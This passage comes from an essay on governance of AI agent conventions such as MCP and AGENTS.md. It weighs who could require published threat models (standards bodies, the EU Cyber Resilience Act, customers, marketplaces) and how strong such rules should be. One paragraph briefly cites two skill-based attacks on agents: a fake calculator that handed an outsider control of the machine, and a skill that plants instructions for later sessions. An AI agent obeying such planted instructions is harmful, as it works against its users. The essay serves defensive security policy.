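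The penalty for ignoring the rule is weak. IANA can decline to register the media type, but an agent finds AGENTS.md by its filename and doesn't need a media type to read it. Registration matters more to A2A, whose agents exchange messages over the web.

For 28 years, nobody was required to document the security risks of robots.txt, the file website owners use to tell search engines and other automated visitors which pages to leave alone. Martijn Koster proposed it in 1994, and it spread by custom, much as AGENTS.md has. In September 2022, Koster and three Google engineers published it as RFC 9309, which had to include a security section because it was an RFC.

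The section is a few paragraphs long and warns that robots.txt does not restrict access, and that listing a page in it shows everyone where the page is. Site owners could have used this warning 28 years earlier. An owner who lists a folder of unpublished accounts to keep it out of search results has published the folder's address. The section also tells developers to treat the file's contents as untrusted. Adding it required no changes to the millions of robots.txt files already in use, so the maintainers of AGENTS.md could add something similar without introducing a schema or required fields. This would not force anyone to comply, just as crawlers that ignored robots.txt before 2022 can still ignore it.

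### What governments can reach

Most government documents on agents are advice. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies issued joint guidance on agentic AI in 2026, and NIST is working on standards for agents. Neither body can order AAIF to publish anything. If they asked for a convention's threat model, their advice would have an effect mostly because companies follow it to satisfy auditors or customers.

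Governments have more control over their own departments. *Whole of AI lifecycle*, part of a standard for agentic AI from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, uses the words "agencies must". One criterion requires an agency to assign responsibilities to its agents and make a human accountable for their decisions. A new criterion could forbid agencies from connecting agents through a convention with no published threat model. This would bind only the agencies, but it would soon affect their suppliers too.

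The strongest law is the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers "products with digital elements". It requires manufacturers to assess a product's cybersecurity risks and keep the assessment in technical files that the authorities can demand. Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027, and a manufacturer that breaks them can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company selling a coding agent in the EU will therefore have to produce a written risk assessment.

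The Act doesn't require an assessment for MCP or AGENTS.md themselves, because a specification isn't a product. It does have rules for foundations that support open-source software used in business, which it calls stewards, and AAIF might be one for MCP's development kits. Stewards need a documented security policy but are exempt from the fines. Companies keep the assessments they write in their own files, where other users of the same convention can't read them.

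The Act could still create demand for public threat models. Manufacturers have to take care over the components they get from others, and without a public threat model, twenty companies that build on MCP would each have to work out the same risks. The OpenSSF Baseline links its threat-modelling item to several of the Act's requirements, though it describes such matches as approximate. European standards bodies could go further by writing a standard for agent products that requires manufacturers to use only conventions with a documented threat model or to write the missing analysis themselves. If that standard were officially recognised, manufacturers that followed it would be presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act.

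### Customers and agent makers

A bank can require a documented threat model in its purchasing rules without any legal authority over the protocol, and a supplier that wants the contract will take that demand to the maintainers. Large customers have already influenced MCP in this way. McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, presents the twelve-month guarantee for deprecated features as a response to companies that could not risk sudden changes, though nobody forced the project to give it. The same release did not introduce a duty to document threats, perhaps because customers hadn't asked for one as insistently.

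Customers have unusual leverage over young projects. An AAIF project needs production use by two unaffiliated organisations to reach the Growth stage, so it would have a good reason to write a threat model if all the likely adopters wanted to see one first. Most customers are too small to negotiate for one and would depend on large customers to ask. But a large customer might accept a private briefing, which wouldn't help the others.

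Agent makers decide which conventions their products support. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, natively reads CLAUDE.md instead of AGENTS.md, even though AGENTS.md is very popular. Agent makers also decide which tools to recommend. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026), a brief from an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, reports that some of these developers route outside tools through directories of vetted ones, while letting users add their own. A directory could refuse a tool whose author hadn't stated what data it accesses and whom it trusts.

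The brief also argues that the controls MCP offers depend on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees alone", and that guidance should be specific to whoever controls each part of the system. Both points are fair, and both are reasons to publish the assumptions implementers have to meet. But the largest agent makers also started these conventions and help govern them, so if they refused a convention until it had a threat model, they would often be refusing their own work.

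A marketplace could require each skill to have a manifest, a short block of structured information that software can check. *Universal Skill Format v1.0*, a proposal from the software security non-profit OWASP, includes the files a skill may read or write, the internet addresses it may contact, a risk level, the result of a security scan and a digital signature. Its sample manifest blocks all network connections except one and forbids the skill from writing to AGENTS.md. An agent that enforced these limits would stop two attacks that researchers have described: the fake calculator that gave an outsider control of the machine, and the skill that leaves instructions for later sessions.

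The manifest has no field for a threat model, and probably doesn't need one. A skill's author can declare what the skill does, while the format's maintainers analyse how a dishonest author could misuse the declaration. For instance, an attacker might claim the lowest risk level, or request broad permissions and rely on users not to read them. The proposal also has limited force, because under it a compliant manifest SHOULD contain the "required" fields, which strictly speaking makes them only recommended.

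### Three strengths of rule

These bodies can make a requirement binding, let authors explain why they haven't met it, or only advise them to meet it. OpenSSF's badges combine all three. BSSw's *OpenSSF Best Practices Badge Program* counts 43 MUST, 10 SHOULD and 14 SUGGESTED criteria for the lowest badge. CHAOSS's *Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) Best Practices Badge* explains that a project has to meet every MUST criterion, and either meet each SHOULD criterion or document its reason for not doing so. It doesn't have to meet the SUGGESTED criteria, but it has to record whether it met each one.

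| Strength | What happens without a threat model | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | The project can't be accepted, promoted or released | Nearly every project has one, and some are thin |
| Document it or explain why not | The project publishes its reason | Some good analyses, some good reasons and some excuses |
| Voluntary | Nothing | Projects with security specialists write one |

Enforcing a binding rule requires someone to read the threat models, which takes time. CNCF tells projects to allow at least three months once a committee member has taken on their application, and says the whole process usually takes five to fifteen months. Its committee members have other jobs, and they check much more than security. A review of that length would be tolerable when a project moves up a stage, which happens once or twice, but impractical for every release of MCP.

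The voluntary approach is the least burdensome and has produced good advice. The W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* asks people who write web specifications for a formal threat model. They can choose their own method but must include a few key elements, such as a diagram of the system with an explanation of each part. But the history of RFCs suggests that authors write little about security when it is optional. Before Postel made security sections compulsory in 1993, the voluntary ones averaged only 39 words.

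A rule of "document it or explain why not" suits a field with such different projects. The maintainers of a format for agent icons might reasonably explain in two sentences why they have nothing to analyse. Public explanations would also give outsiders something to dispute, as researchers disputed the claim in RFC 8342. The weakness of the rule is that a project could truthfully cite lack of time indefinitely.

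AAIF could limit this by combining the rule on media types with its own stages. A Sandbox project could state that nobody has assessed its security, which is honest and quick to write. At the Growth stage, the project would instead need either a threat model or a reason, specific to its design, for not having one. MCP's rule that every proposal must have a security section could work the same way if reviewers refused to accept "none" without an explanation.

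### Would a requirement favour large firms?

Google can assign a security team to a threat model for a weekend, but a student with a clever protocol has no such team. If AAIF required projects to have a threat model, the student might give up or take the project elsewhere, and established companies would face less competition. Those companies would also have helped write the rule, because each of AAIF's eight Platinum members, the highest membership class, has a seat on the Technical Committee that sets the conditions for projects.

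The foundation's own experience gives this objection some weight. Surtani introduced Sandbox because the previous conditions, which required wide use and maintainers from several organisations, were turning away good projects, including a hugely popular developer tool with a single maintainer. The conditions had unintentionally excluded small authors.

However, one person can write a threat model much more easily than they can get a second company to contribute. Leonard wrote the security analysis for Markdown by himself. A threat model for a simple file format might take an afternoon. CNCF TAG Security, the foundation's security advisory group, has a short process in which very early projects document their threat model and security design and get initial feedback without a detailed review. OpenSSF's badges are free, and since February 2026 its website has also let projects record their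 progress on the Baseline (Wheeler, 2026, *Getting an OpenSSF Baseline Badge with the Best Practices Badge System*).

The objection is far stronger against outside audits, which can cost more than a small project will ever earn. CNCF asks for a third-party review only at its highest stage. Before that, it offers a joint assessment, where the advisory group works through the design with the maintainers. CNCF TAG Security's *Strengthening Cloud Native Security* describes this as far lighter than an audit and points out that fixes become more expensive the longer a project waits. The group is promoting its own service, but the DNSSEC and TLS cases support its point about timing.

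A requirement would be hardest to apply to Surtani's example of a popular tool with one maintainer. The Baseline's Level 3 applies to any code project with a large number of regular users, however few people maintain it. That makes sense for users, because their passwords are no safer when the maintainer is an overworked volunteer. But the maintainer would get the heaviest duties when least able to meet them. AAIF's Sandbox currently offers such a person "no funding, no marketing, no scanning". If the foundation required a threat model from them, it would be fair to lend them someone who had written one before. Its security working group, which aims to set an industry benchmark for secure agents, could provide a template and perhaps the people to help.

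Small authors would also benefit from other people's threat models. A large company that builds on MCP can pay specialists to find out what the protocol leaves unprotected, but a student building an MCP server has to rely on what the maintainers publish. The rule would also apply first to projects from large companies, since MCP, AGENTS.md, A2A and Agent Skills all began at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

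Favouritism in the review is a more serious danger than the work of writing a threat model. A committee of competing companies could call a rival's threat model inadequate or repeatedly ask a newcomer for revisions. A fixed list of questions would make this harder, because the committee would have to name the question that the author hadn't answered. AAIF already publishes its reasons for declining a project, so anyone could compare how it treats a lone developer and a Platinum member.
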